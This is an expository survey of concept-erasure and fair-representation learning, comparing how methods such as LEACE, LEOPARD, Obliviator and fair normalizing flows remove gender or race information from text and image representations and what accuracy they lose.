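Real biographies and tweets are a harder test than the engineers and nurses in the last example, because no single feature records the writer's gender or race. Language models such as BERT turn each text into a list of hundreds of numbers and spread information about gender or race across many of them. Researchers have tested most recent erasure methods on the same two collections of text, so we can compare what each method removes and what it loses.

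### The data and the scoring

Bias in Bios contains about 400,000 short biographies from the web. The task is to predict which of 28 professions a person has, and the attribute to hide is gender. About 54% of the people are men, and about 30% are professors. DIAL is a collection of tweets, and the attribute to hide is race, inferred from whether the tweet is in African-American English or Standard American English. The two tasks are to predict whether a tweet is happy or sad and whether it mentions another user.

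In most of these tests, the language model stays frozen and the method edits only its output. Researchers then train new classifiers on the edited representation. Utility is the classifiers' accuracy on profession, sentiment or mention, and leakage is their accuracy on gender or race. Chance is the accuracy of always guessing the larger group. It is about 54% for gender, 50% for race in the balanced versions of DIAL, and 63% for race in an unbalanced version of the sentiment task.

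The papers differ in how thoroughly they test whether the erased label can still be predicted. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* averages the accuracy of a standard small neural network over five runs. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) train three neural networks and seven support vector machines and report the highest accuracy of the ten. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use a deeper network and take the best of three attempts. But they run every erasure method five times and report the run with the best trade-off, so their curves are somewhat optimistic.

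### What linear erasure leaves behind

*LEACE* proves that a linear adversary can do no better than a constant prediction exactly when the groups have the same average representation. If the averages are equal, every linear score has the same average in each group. With a convex loss such as cross-entropy, replacing everyone's score with that average can't increase the loss, so the adversary does at least as well by ignoring the features. If the averages differ, the adversary can start from the best constant prediction and lower its loss by moving its weights slightly in the direction of the difference.

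The smallest edit that makes the averages equal has a closed form. For two groups, let δ be the difference between their averages, μ the overall average and Σ the covariance matrix. The edit is

$$r(x)=x-\frac{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)}{\delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\delta}\;\delta.$$

The fraction is a linear score whose average differs by exactly 1 between the groups, so subtracting δ times this score cancels the difference between the group averages. Among all linear edits that do this, including those that add a constant, this one has the smallest average squared change.

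Linear erasure removes one direction from BERT's 768-dimensional representation. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* reports that a neural network recovered gender from the biographies with 99.4% accuracy before the edit and 98.6% after it. On a balanced version of DIAL, accuracy on race fell from 88.0% to 84.5%. Accuracy on the main tasks hardly changed, at 79.8% for profession and 75.7% for sentiment. On this data, linear erasure therefore preserves utility but offers almost no protection against anyone who trains a nonlinear classifier.

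### Matching the groups' densities

LEOPARD, the projection method in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, compares the groups' whole distributions by their maximum mean discrepancy. For a kernel k, this is

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\mathbb{E}[k(Z_0,Z_0')]+\mathbb{E}[k(Z_1,Z_1')]-2\,\mathbb{E}[k(Z_0,Z_1)].$$

Z₀ and Z₀′ are two random members of group 0, and Z₁ and Z₁′ are two random members of group 1. If the groups have the same distribution, people from different groups are on average as similar as people from the same group, and the expression is zero. With a Gaussian kernel, it is zero only if the distributions are the same.

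The user chooses a rank r, and training searches for the r perpendicular directions along which the groups look most alike. The projection discards everything outside those directions. Because it can't shrink the features it keeps, the method can't lower its loss by doing so. The best version applies *LEACE* first. Gender could be predicted from the 250-dimensional projection with 59.7% accuracy with this step, compared with 88.2% without it. According to the paper, this is because matching densities doesn't explicitly force the averages to agree.

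On the biographies, lowering the rank gave these results:

| Dimensions kept (of 768) | Accuracy on gender | Accuracy on profession |
|---|---|---|
| all, before erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| 750 | 97.1% | 79.1% |
| 500 | 79.7% | 75.5% |
| 350 | 67.4% | 72.7% |
| 250 | 59.7% | 70.1% |
| 150 | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| 50 | 54.1% | 54.1% |

The last steps do by far the most damage to accuracy on profession. Going from 750 dimensions to 500 lowers accuracy on gender by 17 points and on profession by less than 4. Going from 150 to 50 lowers accuracy on gender by less than 2 points and on profession by 11.

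FaRM and KRaM, the two earlier nonlinear methods that lost much of the original information in the synthetic tests, did worse here. Classifiers using their features predicted gender with 58.8% and 56.4% accuracy, and profession with only 55.6% and 51.4%. On DIAL, both methods did better than LEOPARD with 15 of 300 dimensions, with lower accuracy on race (53.7% against 57.2%) and higher accuracy on sentiment (73.9% against 70.2%). A linear projection has to discard whole directions, which loses useful information unnecessarily if race depends on combinations of features.

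### Reducing dependence in small steps

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, trains a series of small nonlinear encoders, using the kernel criterion HSIC to measure dependence. Each round first trains an encoder to lower the HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping the HSIC between its output and the original representation high. It then finds functions of that output that have no covariance with the attribute and as much covariance as possible with the original representation. The values of those functions become the input to the next round.

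A supervised version also rewards dependence on the target label. Both versions normalise the features before measuring HSIC, so rescaling them can't improve the objective.

Akbari and colleagues measure utility and leakage after every round, and each round gives one point on a curve. When they tried to get the same result by training a single encoder once, accuracy on gender and profession fell at first, then levelled off and oscillated without reaching chance. With repeated rounds, their classifiers' accuracy fell to chance on all three tasks. The best earlier method in each comparison stopped 8 to 14 percentage points above chance.

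They also varied how strongly race and sentiment were linked in the training tweets. In the 80% split, for example, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones are in African-American English. The features came from DeepMoji, a model that learned to predict emoji, and the method did not use the sentiment labels:

| Split | Sentiment before erasure | Sentiment at 65% accuracy on race | Sentiment at 55% accuracy on race |
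|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75.4% | 74.8% | 74.5% |
| 60% | 75.6% | 72.9% | 69.6% |
| 70% | 74.2% | 68.8% | 62.8% |
| 80% | 72.4% | 64.1% | 57.8% |

Removing race barely lowers sentiment accuracy when the two are unrelated, but lowers it by nearly 15 points in the most skewed split. Akbari and colleagues attribute this drop to skewed samples giving a biased estimate of the true dependence. But accuracy would still drop with a perfect estimate. If happy and sad tweets are equally common, making the representation independent of race limits accuracy to 70% in the 80% split, as in the table of limits for repeated projection.

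### Recovering the original from the features and the attribute

Simai and colleagues define what an eraser should keep in a different way. Their encoder produces Z from X, and a decoder then tries to rebuild X from Z together with the attribute A. The decoder is given A, so Z doesn't have to contain it, but Z has to supply everything else. Training minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|X-d(Z,A)\|^2+\lambda\,\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,A),$$

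where d is the decoder. There is no adversary, and the method doesn't use the target labels.

Their theorem assumes that X is a one-to-one function of A and some remaining content U, and that U is independent of A. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and Z is independent of A, then

$$I(X;Z)=H(X\mid A)=H(U),$$

and no other deterministic representation that is independent of A keeps more information about X. Perfect reconstruction means that H(X|Z,A) = 0, the same condition that perfect erasure functions have to meet to reach their ceiling, and the decoder turns it into something a network can be trained on.

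As with those functions, preserving all the information doesn't by itself preserve its meaning. Suppose X records only gender and profession, and male engineers, female engineers, male nurses and female nurses are equally common. Let Z be 1 for male engineers and female nurses and 0 for everyone else. Z is independent of gender, and anyone who knows both Z and the gender can work out the profession, so both conditions of the theorem hold. But Z alone gives no information about profession. Simai and colleagues rule out such relabelling with a further assumption, which holds, for example, if no two values of U are equally common. If 60% of each gender were engineers, Z would be 1 for 60% of men and 40% of women, so it would no longer be independent of gender.

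When reconstruction is only approximate, the error in recovering U is at most the reconstruction error multiplied by a constant. The constant is large if a small change in X can correspond to a large change in U. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that Z has kept a useful feature that accounts for little of the variation in X.

The assumption that U is independent of A fails for the biographies, where some professions have far more women than others. Simai and colleagues tested the effect of such failures in a simulation. U consists of three independent, normally distributed numbers. A score mixes the first of them with noise,

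$$s=\alpha\,U_0+\sqrt{1-\alpha^2}\;\varepsilon,$$

and A is the quarter of the population that s falls into. At α = 0 the assumption holds, and at α = 1 the first number determines A. The other two are unrelated to A throughout.

At every α tested, a neural network recovered A from Z with about 25% accuracy, which is chance for four groups. The two unrelated numbers remained almost perfectly recoverable. Only the first number became harder to recover as α increased, gradually at first and then severely. This loss is unavoidable, because even the best independent code would preserve only about 78% of the first number's variance at α = 0.5 and about 10% at α = 1. An ideal encoder could achieve this by ranking the members of each group, as in the table of five savings grades, and giving people with the same rank the same code. So the method appears to lose the content linked to the attribute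 and little else, at least in a simulation with three hidden numbers.

### Why reconstruction instead of HSIC

Obliviator uses HSIC both to remove the attribute and to preserve everything else. Simai and colleagues keep it for removal but object to the second use, because a representation with more HSIC doesn't necessarily have more information. Their counterexample uses two pairs of normally distributed numbers with different correlations, say 0.5 and 0.9. The first pair has 0.21 bits of mutual information and the second has 1.20. Scaling down one number in a pair doesn't change the pair's mutual information, but it lowers HSIC continuously towards zero if the kernel's width is fixed. Rescaling can therefore give both pairs the same HSIC. This means no formula can convert HSIC into mutual information, because the same HSIC can correspond to different amounts of mutual information.

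The objection doesn't apply to removal, where the target is zero and the two measures agree. It also doesn't apply directly to Obliviator as implemented, which normalises the features. Simai and colleagues accept this but point out that normalising isn't enough to give the two measures the same maximum. A feature with little variance can still contribute little to HSIC while carrying most of the information about profession.

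### KINDER and FairSplit

In *KINDER*, Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues (2026) pass the representation through many random cosine functions, calculate the average result for each group, and project out the directions in which those averages differ. With two groups, the simplest version removes a single direction. This amounts to linear erasure in a larger, nonlinear feature space. Akbari and colleagues criticise earlier kernel methods for this limitation, because an adversary can apply a further nonlinear function to the edited features. Mogharabin and colleagues state that their projection equalises the chosen group statistics but doesn't remove all dependence.

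KINDER's main results for text concern the fairness of predictions rather than leakage. On the biographies, accuracy on profession rose from 80.9% to 81.9%, and the root-mean-square gap between men's and women's true positive rates across professions fell from 16.2 to 15.2 points. *LEACE* reduced it to 14.5. On Moji, a set of tweets labelled for sentiment and race, the gap fell from 17.5 to 14.1 points and accuracy fell from 80.1% to 79.2%. Obliviator reduced the gap on the biographies much further, from 15.7 to 4.6 points, so KINDER may lose little accuracy because it removes less information.

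*FAIRSPLIT* (Shkabrii, Beer et al., 2026) changes the encoder while it learns the task. It divides the encoder's features into a fair part, which the classifier uses, and a sensitive part, which the classifier ignores. Each feature goes to the fair part if its values vary less within target classes than within sensitive groups. Training lowers the HSIC, a measure of dependence, between the fair part and the sensitive attribute and raises it between the sensitive part and the attribute, so the sensitive part can hold the information removed from the fair part.

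For a linear classifier with K classes whose weights are at most B in size, they prove that

$$\Delta\le c\,B\,\sqrt{K\,d}\,\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}(Z,A)},$$

where d is the number of features in the fair part and c depends on the sizes of the groups. However, Δ is the difference between the groups' average scores, and the HSIC in this bound uses linear kernels, so it detects only differences between group averages. As in the scaling example, the groups can have the same average score and still pass a cutoff at different rates.

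### What erasure costs near chance

Simai and colleagues ran their own method and Obliviator on biographies encoded by four language models. The range for Obliviator covers its versions with and without profession labels:

| Language model | Accuracy on gender | Profession, reconstruction method | Profession, Obliviator |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | about 56% | about 74% | 56–61% |
| GPT-2 | about 58% | about 70% | 56–65% |
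| LLaMA 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | about 63% | about 81% | 66–74% |
| DeepSeek (7 billion parameters) | about 57% | about 76% | 50–70% |

With BERT, accuracy on profession was 80.5% before erasure. It fell by about 6 points with the reconstruction method and by about 20 to 25 with Obliviator. Removing the last of the gender information again lowers accuracy on profession considerably. In another test with BERT, training the reconstruction method for 500 passes through the data instead of 200 lowered accuracy on gender from 60.4% to 54.7% and on profession from 76.3% to 72.3%.

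Unequal base rates alone don't explain these losses. In the tests of LEOPARD, the shares of men and women predicted to be in each profession differed by a total of 0.57 before erasure. If their true professions differ by about as much, the argument from the lending example limits an independent predictor to about 87% accuracy, and BERT was less accurate than that even before erasure. The texts may contain too little information about profession that is separate from gender, or the methods may be discarding more than they need to. The large differences between methods suggest that some of the loss is avoidable.

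Akbari and colleagues argue that stronger language models lose less information about profession when gender is erased because they represent the two more separately. They found better trade-offs for LLaMA and DeepSeek than for BERT, and only a mild loss on DeepSeek when Obliviator could use the profession labels. They conclude that the trade-off may reflect what a particular model has learned rather than an inherent link between profession and gender.

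The later results support this only in part. Stronger models tend to have more useful features after erasure, but the evidence that they lose less is mixed. DeepSeek's features remain more useful than BERT's after reconstruction-based erasure, but they start higher, at 84.8%, and so lose about 8.5 points compared with BERT's 6.5. LLaMA loses only about 2 points, but a classifier can still predict gender from its features with 63% accuracy. In this rerun, Obliviator's best result on DeepSeek was about 70%, a substantial loss.

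### Why chance accuracy doesn't prove independence

Even an ideal classifier can do no better than chance when the features carry information about the label. In the unbalanced version of DIAL, 63% of the tweets are in Standard American English. Suppose a feature is present in 60% of the African-American English tweets and 36% of the others. Standard American English is then slightly more common among tweets with the feature and far more common among tweets without it, so the best guess is always Standard American English, and no classifier can exceed 63% accuracy. But the feature carries about 0.04 bits of information about race, and a rule that selects tweets with the feature would select the two groups at rates that differ by 24 percentage points.

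Something similar happens in the biographies. A classifier could predict gender from LEOPARD's 50-dimensional features with 54.1% accuracy, when chance was 53.5%. But a profession classifier trained on the same features predicted professions at different rates for men and women, and these differences added up to 0.29 across professions. If we group the professions it predicted more often for men, the share of men assigned to that group is about 14 percentage points higher than the share of women. This difference would be zero if the features were independent of gender.

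In practice, classifiers also miss information about a label that a better classifier would find. When Akbari and colleagues trained one larger encoder in a single step, neural networks predicted gender from its output no better than chance, but a support vector machine did so with about 80% accuracy. The neural networks reached similar accuracy after the researchers reduced the number of features, so the original output had contained the information in a form that was hard for the networks to learn from. On DIAL's mention task, a neural network predicted race from Simai and colleagues' features with 52.9% accuracy, while a much simpler method that compares each tweet with its nearest neighbours reached 57.3%.

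The same problem can make features look less useful than they are. Simai and colleagues also used their decoder to rebuild everyone's representation as if they all had the same gender. These rebuilt representations depend only on Z, but a new classifier predicted profession from them with almost 80% accuracy, compared with about 74% from Z directly in the table above. If both encoders used the same penalty, the classifier trained on Z missed some of the information about profession in Z, and the gender classifier could also have missed information about gender.

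Simai and colleagues therefore tested for dependence without training a classifier. A permutation test calculates HSIC on held-out tweets, shuffles the race labels many times, and checks whether the real labels give an unusually high value. They repeated it on 20 separate samples. At the 5% level they used, about one rejection in 20 would be expected if the features were independent of race:

| Tweets per sample | Rejections, mention task | Rejections, sentiment task |
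|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| 2,000 | 4 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| 5,000 | 13 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

With the original BERT features, the test rejected independence in every sample of every size. Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of at least 67, so the remaining dependence is weak but real, and an adversary with more tweets could detect it more reliably.

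## Census, credit and chest X-ray data: independence overall or within each outcome

The methods tested on biographies and tweets mostly aimed at marginal independence, in which the representation has the same distribution in every group. An alternative, class-conditional independence, requires this only among people with the same outcome. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026) compared the two on tabular data and chest X-rays in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* They conclude that removing all information about the group can make a model less fair by increasing the differences in error rates between groups.

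### What each kind of independence guarantees

Suppose a disease affects 10% of women and 30% of men, and a model flags patients for treatment. If the model's features are marginally independent of sex, it satisfies demographic parity, flagging the same share of women and men, say 20%. Even if it ranks patients perfectly, it then flags 10 healthy women in every 100 and misses 10 of the 30 sick men in every 100. Its true positive rate is 100% for women and 67% for men, so it violates equalized odds.

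If the features are class-conditionally independent of sex, the model satisfies equalized odds. It might flag 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones, whatever their sex. It then flags 17% of women and 31% of men, which violates demographic parity. In general, if π₀ and π₁ are the base rates and both groups have the same true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR),

$$P(\hat Y=1\mid A=1)-P(\hat Y=1\mid A=0)=(\pi_1-\pi_0)(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}).$$

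When base rates are unequal, the difference is zero only if the model flags sick and healthy patients equally often. This is the same conflict as in the lending example.

Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, extend this to approximate independence. Let ε be the difference between the groups' positive rates, and let ρ be the larger of the differences in their true and false positive rates. Then in each group

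$$|\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR}|\le\frac{\varepsilon+\rho}{|\pi_1-\pi_0|}.$$

In the disease example, a model that allows 5 percentage points for each has a true positive rate at most 50 points above its false positive rate. Up to a point, randomised features can reach this bound. Replacing useful, class-conditionally independent features with a constant for a random share of people shrinks their parity gap and usefulness in the same proportion. Matsui Smola and Smola tested adversarial training and two other methods on income data and COMPAS, and most of the features these methods produced fell well below the bound.

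Both kinds of independence also conflict with calibration within groups. If a risk score is calibrated within groups, 30% of the women and 30% of the men with a score of 30% are sick. In the class-conditional example, 47% of the flagged women and 77% of the flagged men are sick. Marginal independence gives women and men the same average score although their disease rates are 20 points apart, so the average score must be too high for women, too low for men, or both.

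### The datasets and the test

Parikh and colleagues used five tabular datasets and two tasks from CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays. They created four versions of each tabular dataset. One had its natural base rates and one had equal base rates. For the other two, they removed 50% or 75% of the positive examples from the group with the lower rate. For the X-rays, they removed half of the images of women who had the condition. Their main comparison uses the 50% version:

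| Data | Outcome | Groups | Base rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult census | income above $50,000 | women, men | 6%, 31% |
| Dutch census | high-level occupation | women, men | 20%, 62% |
| Communities and Crime | violent crime rate above the median | communities with a smaller or larger share of Black residents | 15%, 69% |
| Taiwan credit | default next month | women, men | 12%, 25% |
| COMPAS | reoffending within two years | white, Black defendants | 24%, 54% |
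| CheXpert | edema (fluid in the lungs) | women, men | 21%, 31% |
| CheXpert | cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | women, men | 9%, 16% |

The experiments used fair normalizing flows to make the features independent of the group. A normalizing flow is an invertible network whose output density can be calculated exactly. The standard fair version trains one flow for each group and penalises differences between the groups' output densities, so the penalty doesn't depend on how much an adversary has learned. For class-conditional independence, the penalty compares the groups separately within each outcome. Because the flows are invertible, they can't remove group differences by discarding information, and instead have to give people from different groups the same representation even when their records differ.

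The 1,800 tabular runs covered seven penalty weights, two network sizes, two sets of input features and three random seeds for each version of each dataset. The 60 imaging runs also included adversarial training and a penalty on maximum mean discrepancy. To measure decodability, Parikh and colleagues trained several new classifiers, from logistic regression to neural networks, on held-out data and took the highest AUC.

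### Accuracy and error rates

The next table shows results at the strongest penalty. Each cell gives the figures for ordinary training, marginal independence and class-conditional independence, in that order. The parity gap is the difference between the groups' positive rates, and the odds gap measures the difference in their error rates.

| Data | AUC on the task | Parity gap | Odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|
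| Adult census | 0.89, 0.79, 0.86 | 0.40, 0.04, 0.17 | 0.28, 0.40, 0.08 |
| Dutch census | 0.90, 0.71, 0.89 | 0.30, 0.01, 0.27 | 0.05, 0.31, 0.03 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.85, 0.67, 0.85 | 0.43, 0.05, 0.40 | 0.20, 0.28, 0.28 |
| Taiwan credit | 0.75, 0.68, 0.75 | 0.07, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.08, 0.14, 0.01 |
| COMPAS | 0.71, 0.64, 0.69 | 0.21, 0.02, 0.10 | 0.15, 0.11, 0.04 |
| Edema | 0.84, 0.83, 0.83 | 0.15, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.02 |
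| Cardiomegaly | 0.85, 0.84, 0.84 | 0.13, 0.01, 0.04 | 0.09, 0.05, 0.01 |

The conflict is clearest in the Dutch census data. Marginal alignment cut the parity gap from 0.30 to 0.01, but it also cut AUC from 0.90 to 0.71 and raised the odds gap from 0.05 to 0.31. Class-conditional alignment kept AUC at 0.89 with an odds gap of 0.03, but left most of the parity gap. Class-conditional alignment didn't reduce the odds gap on Communities and Crime, but one of the subgroups that the flow had to match in that dataset has fewer than 80 examples.

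Marginal alignment lowered the decodability of sex on the Dutch data from 0.77 to 0.52. But among people with the same outcome, decodability was 0.79, slightly higher than the 0.77 with ordinary training. Someone who knew people's occupations could therefore still recover their sex from the features about as well as before.

Less than half of the drop in AUC came from requiring parity, and the rest came from aligning all the features. When Parikh and colleagues left the features alone and aligned only the final risk score across the sexes, the parity gap was again 0.01 but AUC was 0.81. The odds gap was still 0.26, so the conflict with equalized odds doesn't depend on the flows.

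The odds gap also depends on the cutoff. The table uses the cutoff that maximized the true positive rate minus the false positive rate on validation data. At a fixed cutoff of 0.5, the marginally aligned model's odds gap on the Adult data falls from 0.40 to 0.06, because the model then predicts a high income for very few people of either sex. On the Dutch data, the gap at 0.5 is still 0.22.

A more serious problem is that the class-conditional results look much worse in an appendix listing individual runs that are supposed to be from the same setting. On the Dutch data, AUC is 0.86 or 0.87 and the odds gap is 0.06 or 0.07, no better than with ordinary training. On the Adult data, the odds gap is between 0.41 and 0.48, whereas the main table reports 0.08. Sex was also much more decodable within each outcome in those Adult runs, at around 0.8 compared with 0.55, so the flows may have failed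 to align the features. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The individual runs for marginal alignment agree with the main table, so the evidence against marginal alignment is firmer than the evidence for class-conditional alignment.

### Why marginal alignment helped on the X-rays

Marginal alignment lowered the odds gap on COMPAS and both X-ray tasks. The formula for the parity gap suggests why this happened on the X-rays. A classifier with an AUC of about 0.84 typically has a true positive rate about 0.5 above its false positive rate. For edema the base rates differ by 0.10, so equal error rates would produce a parity gap of about 0.05. Ordinary training produced a parity gap of 0.15, so the model's predictions exaggerated the difference between men and women. Full marginal alignment reduced the parity gap to 0.01, below the level that equal error rates would produce, so the remaining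 odds gap of 0.05 probably runs in the opposite direction from the original one.

A weaker penalty should then do better than a strong one, and it did. For edema, marginal alignment at about half strength left a parity gap of 0.07 and an odds gap of 0.019, close to the odds gap of 0.016 under the strongest class-conditional penalty. For cardiomegaly, the odds gap was 0.010 with marginal alignment and 0.014 with the class-conditional penalty. AUC was nearly the same for both methods. Parikh and colleagues suggest that earlier studies may have found benefits from removing demographic information because their methods failed to remove all of it.

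The AUC for edema barely fell on the X-rays. Two likely reasons are that the base rates differed only slightly and that X-rays contain a lot of information about sex that is unrelated to edema. Classifiers predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 from ordinary features and about 0.6 from aligned ones.

### How much information remained

No method reached exact independence. With marginal alignment, the group was still decodable at 0.52 to 0.58 on the tabular data and at 0.62 to 0.64 on the X-rays. None of the 18 class-conditional X-ray models passed a test that required decodability close to chance, although their final scores were much better aligned than their features. At the strongest setting, classifiers recovered sex from the score within each outcome with an AUC of only about 0.51.

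Adversarial training was far worse at removing information about sex. Parikh and colleagues tried a marginal and a class-conditional adversary on the X-rays, with eight strengths and five seeds, and could still recover sex from the features with an AUC of about 0.95. Yet the marginal adversary's odds gap for edema was only 0.03. As in the audit by Cerrato and colleagues, a model could make fairly equal decisions while its features still revealed the attribute.

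A separate exploration with a single seed covered 51 configurations of other methods on edema at its natural base rates. LEACE left sex decodable at 0.96. Obliviator reduced this to chance but lowered task AUC from 0.84 to about 0.75. In their best settings, penalties on maximum mean discrepancy and HSIC brought sex decoding near chance, with task AUCs of around 0.8. One control compressed the ordinary features without any fairness penalty. In its best setting, sex was decodable at 0.55 and task AUC was still about 0.83. Much of the information about sex in ordinary features therefore seems unnecessary for the diagnosis.

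### What class-conditional independence costs

Class-conditional alignment made calibration worse. With ordinary training, the edema score was right on average for women and 1 percentage point too low for men. With class-conditional alignment, it was 5 points too high for women and 2 too low for men. With marginal alignment, these errors grew to 7 and 3 points. On most datasets, the difference between the two groups' errors under marginal alignment was close to the difference in their base rates, as expected when both groups get the same average score. On the Dutch data, the model overestimated women's chances of a high-level occupation by 22 points and underestimated men's by the same amount.

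The class-conditional version can also hide differences within an outcome. Suppose half of the men with a disease have a severe case but only a fifth of the women do, because doctors diagnose men later. A feature that encoded severity would carry information about sex even among sick patients. To make the representation independent of sex within each class, an encoder must either blur severity or give some severely ill men the same representation as mildly ill women. A doctor who used that representation to set priorities could miss how ill those men are. The label "sick" doesn't record severity, so neither AUC nor the odds gap would reveal the problem.

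A milder requirement is that both groups have the same average score within each outcome. Parikh and colleagues added this as a penalty on the Dutch data, and it removed the differences between the averages. But the odds gap stayed between 0.05 and 0.08, because the scores were still distributed differently around those averages. At the strongest penalty, the calibration difference between the sexes rose from 0.22 to 0.41.

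### When the link between attribute and outcome changes

Class-conditional independence has an advantage when base rates change after training. Within each group, the overall distribution of Z is a mixture:

$$p(z\mid a)=\pi_a\,p(z\mid Y=1,a)+(1-\pi_a)\,p(z\mid Y=0,a).$$

Suppose a disease becomes more common among women but looks the same in each patient as before. This changes the weights but not the two distributions on the right, so if those distributions matched across groups before, they still match. Marginal independence depends on the weights, so it can disappear. In one test, Parikh and colleagues trained models with equal base rates and evaluated them after removing 75% of one group's positive examples. The marginal model's parity gap rose from 0.02 to 0.19. The class-conditional model's odds gap stayed low, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after, but its parity gap rose from 0.01 to 0.32.

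The same property makes class-conditional training attractive when the link between attribute and outcome is an accident of data collection. Reimers, Bodesheim and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional Adversarial Debiasing*, give the example of a classifier for cats and dogs whose training set contains mostly dark dogs and light cats. A classifier that doesn't use fur colour and is always right will still predict "dog" more often for dark animals in that set. A penalty on marginal dependence therefore penalises the classifier the developers want, while a class-conditional penalty doesn't, because the classifier predicts "dog" for every dog, whatever its colour.

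They prove this for a linear model. Let S be the part of the image that determines the species, with Y = ζS, and let the fur colour be A = αS plus independent noise. A perfect classifier outputs Ŷ = Y, so

$$\mathrm{Cov}(\hat Y,A)=\zeta\alpha\,\mathrm{Var}(S).$$

This covariance is nonzero whenever the training set is biased (α ≠ 0). Once Y is known, however, Ŷ adds no information, and the remaining covariance is zero. If fur colour and species are unrelated in the data the classifier is used on, class-conditional independence in that data also implies marginal independence.

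Reimers and colleagues built three class-conditional penalties, based on mutual information, HSIC and a form of maximum correlation. They first tested these on tiny synthetic images in which every training cross was green and every training square was violet. On test images with random colours, shape recognition was 81.9% accurate with ordinary training, 73.6% to 77.1% with four earlier debiasing methods, and 84.0% to 85.4% with the new penalties. Removing the conditioning from the HSIC penalty lowered its accuracy from 84.6% to 74.4%.

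The ablation is stronger evidence that conditioning matters than the comparison with the earlier methods. One of those methods already gave its adversary the true label, which is the usual way to train for class-conditional independence, yet that method was right only 74.7% of the time. Reimers and colleagues also tuned the settings for their own penalties but used published settings for the other methods.

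On real photographs of cats and dogs, the conditional HSIC penalty did better than the unconditional one at every level of bias where fur colour didn't completely determine species. When 90% of the dogs were dark and 90% of the cats were light, accuracy was 79.1% with the conditional penalty, 75.7% with the unconditional one and 77.3% with ordinary training. When colour completely determined species, the conditional penalty hardly helped, because colour didn't vary within either class.

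Reimers and colleagues point out that their model doesn't fit many fairness problems. Sex, for example, has a real effect on absence from work because of pregnancy, and that effect remains when a system that predicts absence is put into use. The proof therefore doesn't settle which kind of independence to require when predicting income or disease.

### Why independence can't help when the test data resemble the training data

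*Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) examines when independence improves accuracy for the groups themselves. It splits the input into features caused by the disease and features caused by the attribute. Like *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, it proves that when the training and test data have the same distribution, a fair representation can't be both effective (removing information about the attribute that ordinary training would have kept) and harmless (keeping everything relevant to Y).

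The proof assumes that ordinary training keeps only information that helps to predict Y. Debiasing can be effective only if the trained representation contains information about the attribute, so that information must help to predict Y on the training data. Debiasing is harmless only if the same information is useless for predicting Y on the test data. For debiasing to be both effective and harmless, the two datasets must therefore differ.

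One step of the proof wrongly assumes that a fair representation must ignore every feature caused by the attribute. Suppose a blood marker measures the severity of a disease but is always one unit higher in men, and severity has the same distribution in both sexes. Subtracting one unit from men's values requires knowing their sex, but the result is independent of sex and keeps all the information about severity. If ordinary training had kept both the raw marker and sex, the corrected marker would be effective and harmless. Even so, the best representation that satisfies a constraint can't predict the same data better than the best representation without it. As Jones and colleagues acknowledge, a constraint may still help when there is too little training data, by making a network less likely to learn accidental patterns.

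They tested this in 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin images and retinal photographs, with sex, age, race or skin type as the attribute. When the training and test images came from the same unaltered data, adversarial training never gave a clear improvement for either group, and it often lowered accuracy.

They then damaged one group's training data by blurring half of its positive images, removing half of them, or labelling half of them as healthy, and tested on unaltered images. Adversarial training raised accuracy for that group only when the damage was blurring and the attribute was easy to recognise from the image. When the attribute was hard to recognise, it substantially lowered accuracy for both groups. This may be because the features that faintly reveal such an attribute are entangled with the signs of disease, so an encoder can't remove one without the other.

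A class-conditional version showed the same trends, so conditioning on the outcome doesn't by itself make the approach work. The experiments also rely on the assumption that the original datasets are unbiased, which they may not be. Jones and colleagues note that this assumption is hard to avoid, because anyone with truly unbiased data could train on it directly.

### No guarantee for unknown tasks

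Either kind of independence is specific to a population, and class-conditional independence is also specific to an outcome. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, show that only a constant representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population. If a decision rule accepts some people and rejects others, one can always find accepted people in one group and rejected people in the other. In a population made up only of those people, the rule accepts all of one group and none of the other.

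The proof uses an extreme population, but milder shifts in population are common. A credit bureau might make its grades independent of the group among all borrowers in a city. If one bank branch attracts mostly wealthy applicants from one group and mostly poor applicants from the other, the grades will differ between the groups at that branch.

Fixing the population doesn't solve the problem for equalized odds. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks with outcomes Y₁ and Y₂ and a representation that allows perfect predictions of both. To guarantee equalized odds for everyone who uses it, even the perfect predictor of Y₁ must satisfy equalized odds when somebody uses it to predict Y₂, and vice versa. Hence

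$$Y_1\perp A\mid Y_2\qquad\text{and}\qquad Y_2\perp A\mid Y_1.$$

The first condition makes the ratio of Y₁ = 1 to Y₁ = 0 the same in both groups for each value of Y₂, and the second does the same with the outcomes swapped. If all four combinations of the outcomes occur, these ratios determine the share of each combination, so the shares, and therefore each task's base rate, must also be the same in both groups. So if the base rates differ between the groups for even one task, no representation can provide the guarantee and also allow perfect predictions of both outcomes. The argument doesn't apply when the second outcome is the same as the first or its opposite, as with repayment and default. It also doesn't show how useful a representation can be if it only has to predict the outcomes fairly well.

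### Where marginal independence is still reasonable

Parikh and colleagues write that there is no reason to prefer marginal to class-conditional independence, but their results and discussion suggest some exceptions. If base rates are equal, class-conditional independence implies marginal independence, and a perfect predictor satisfies both. If they are nearly equal, as in the Taiwan data, where the natural default rates are 21% and 24%, parity alone requires little loss of accuracy.

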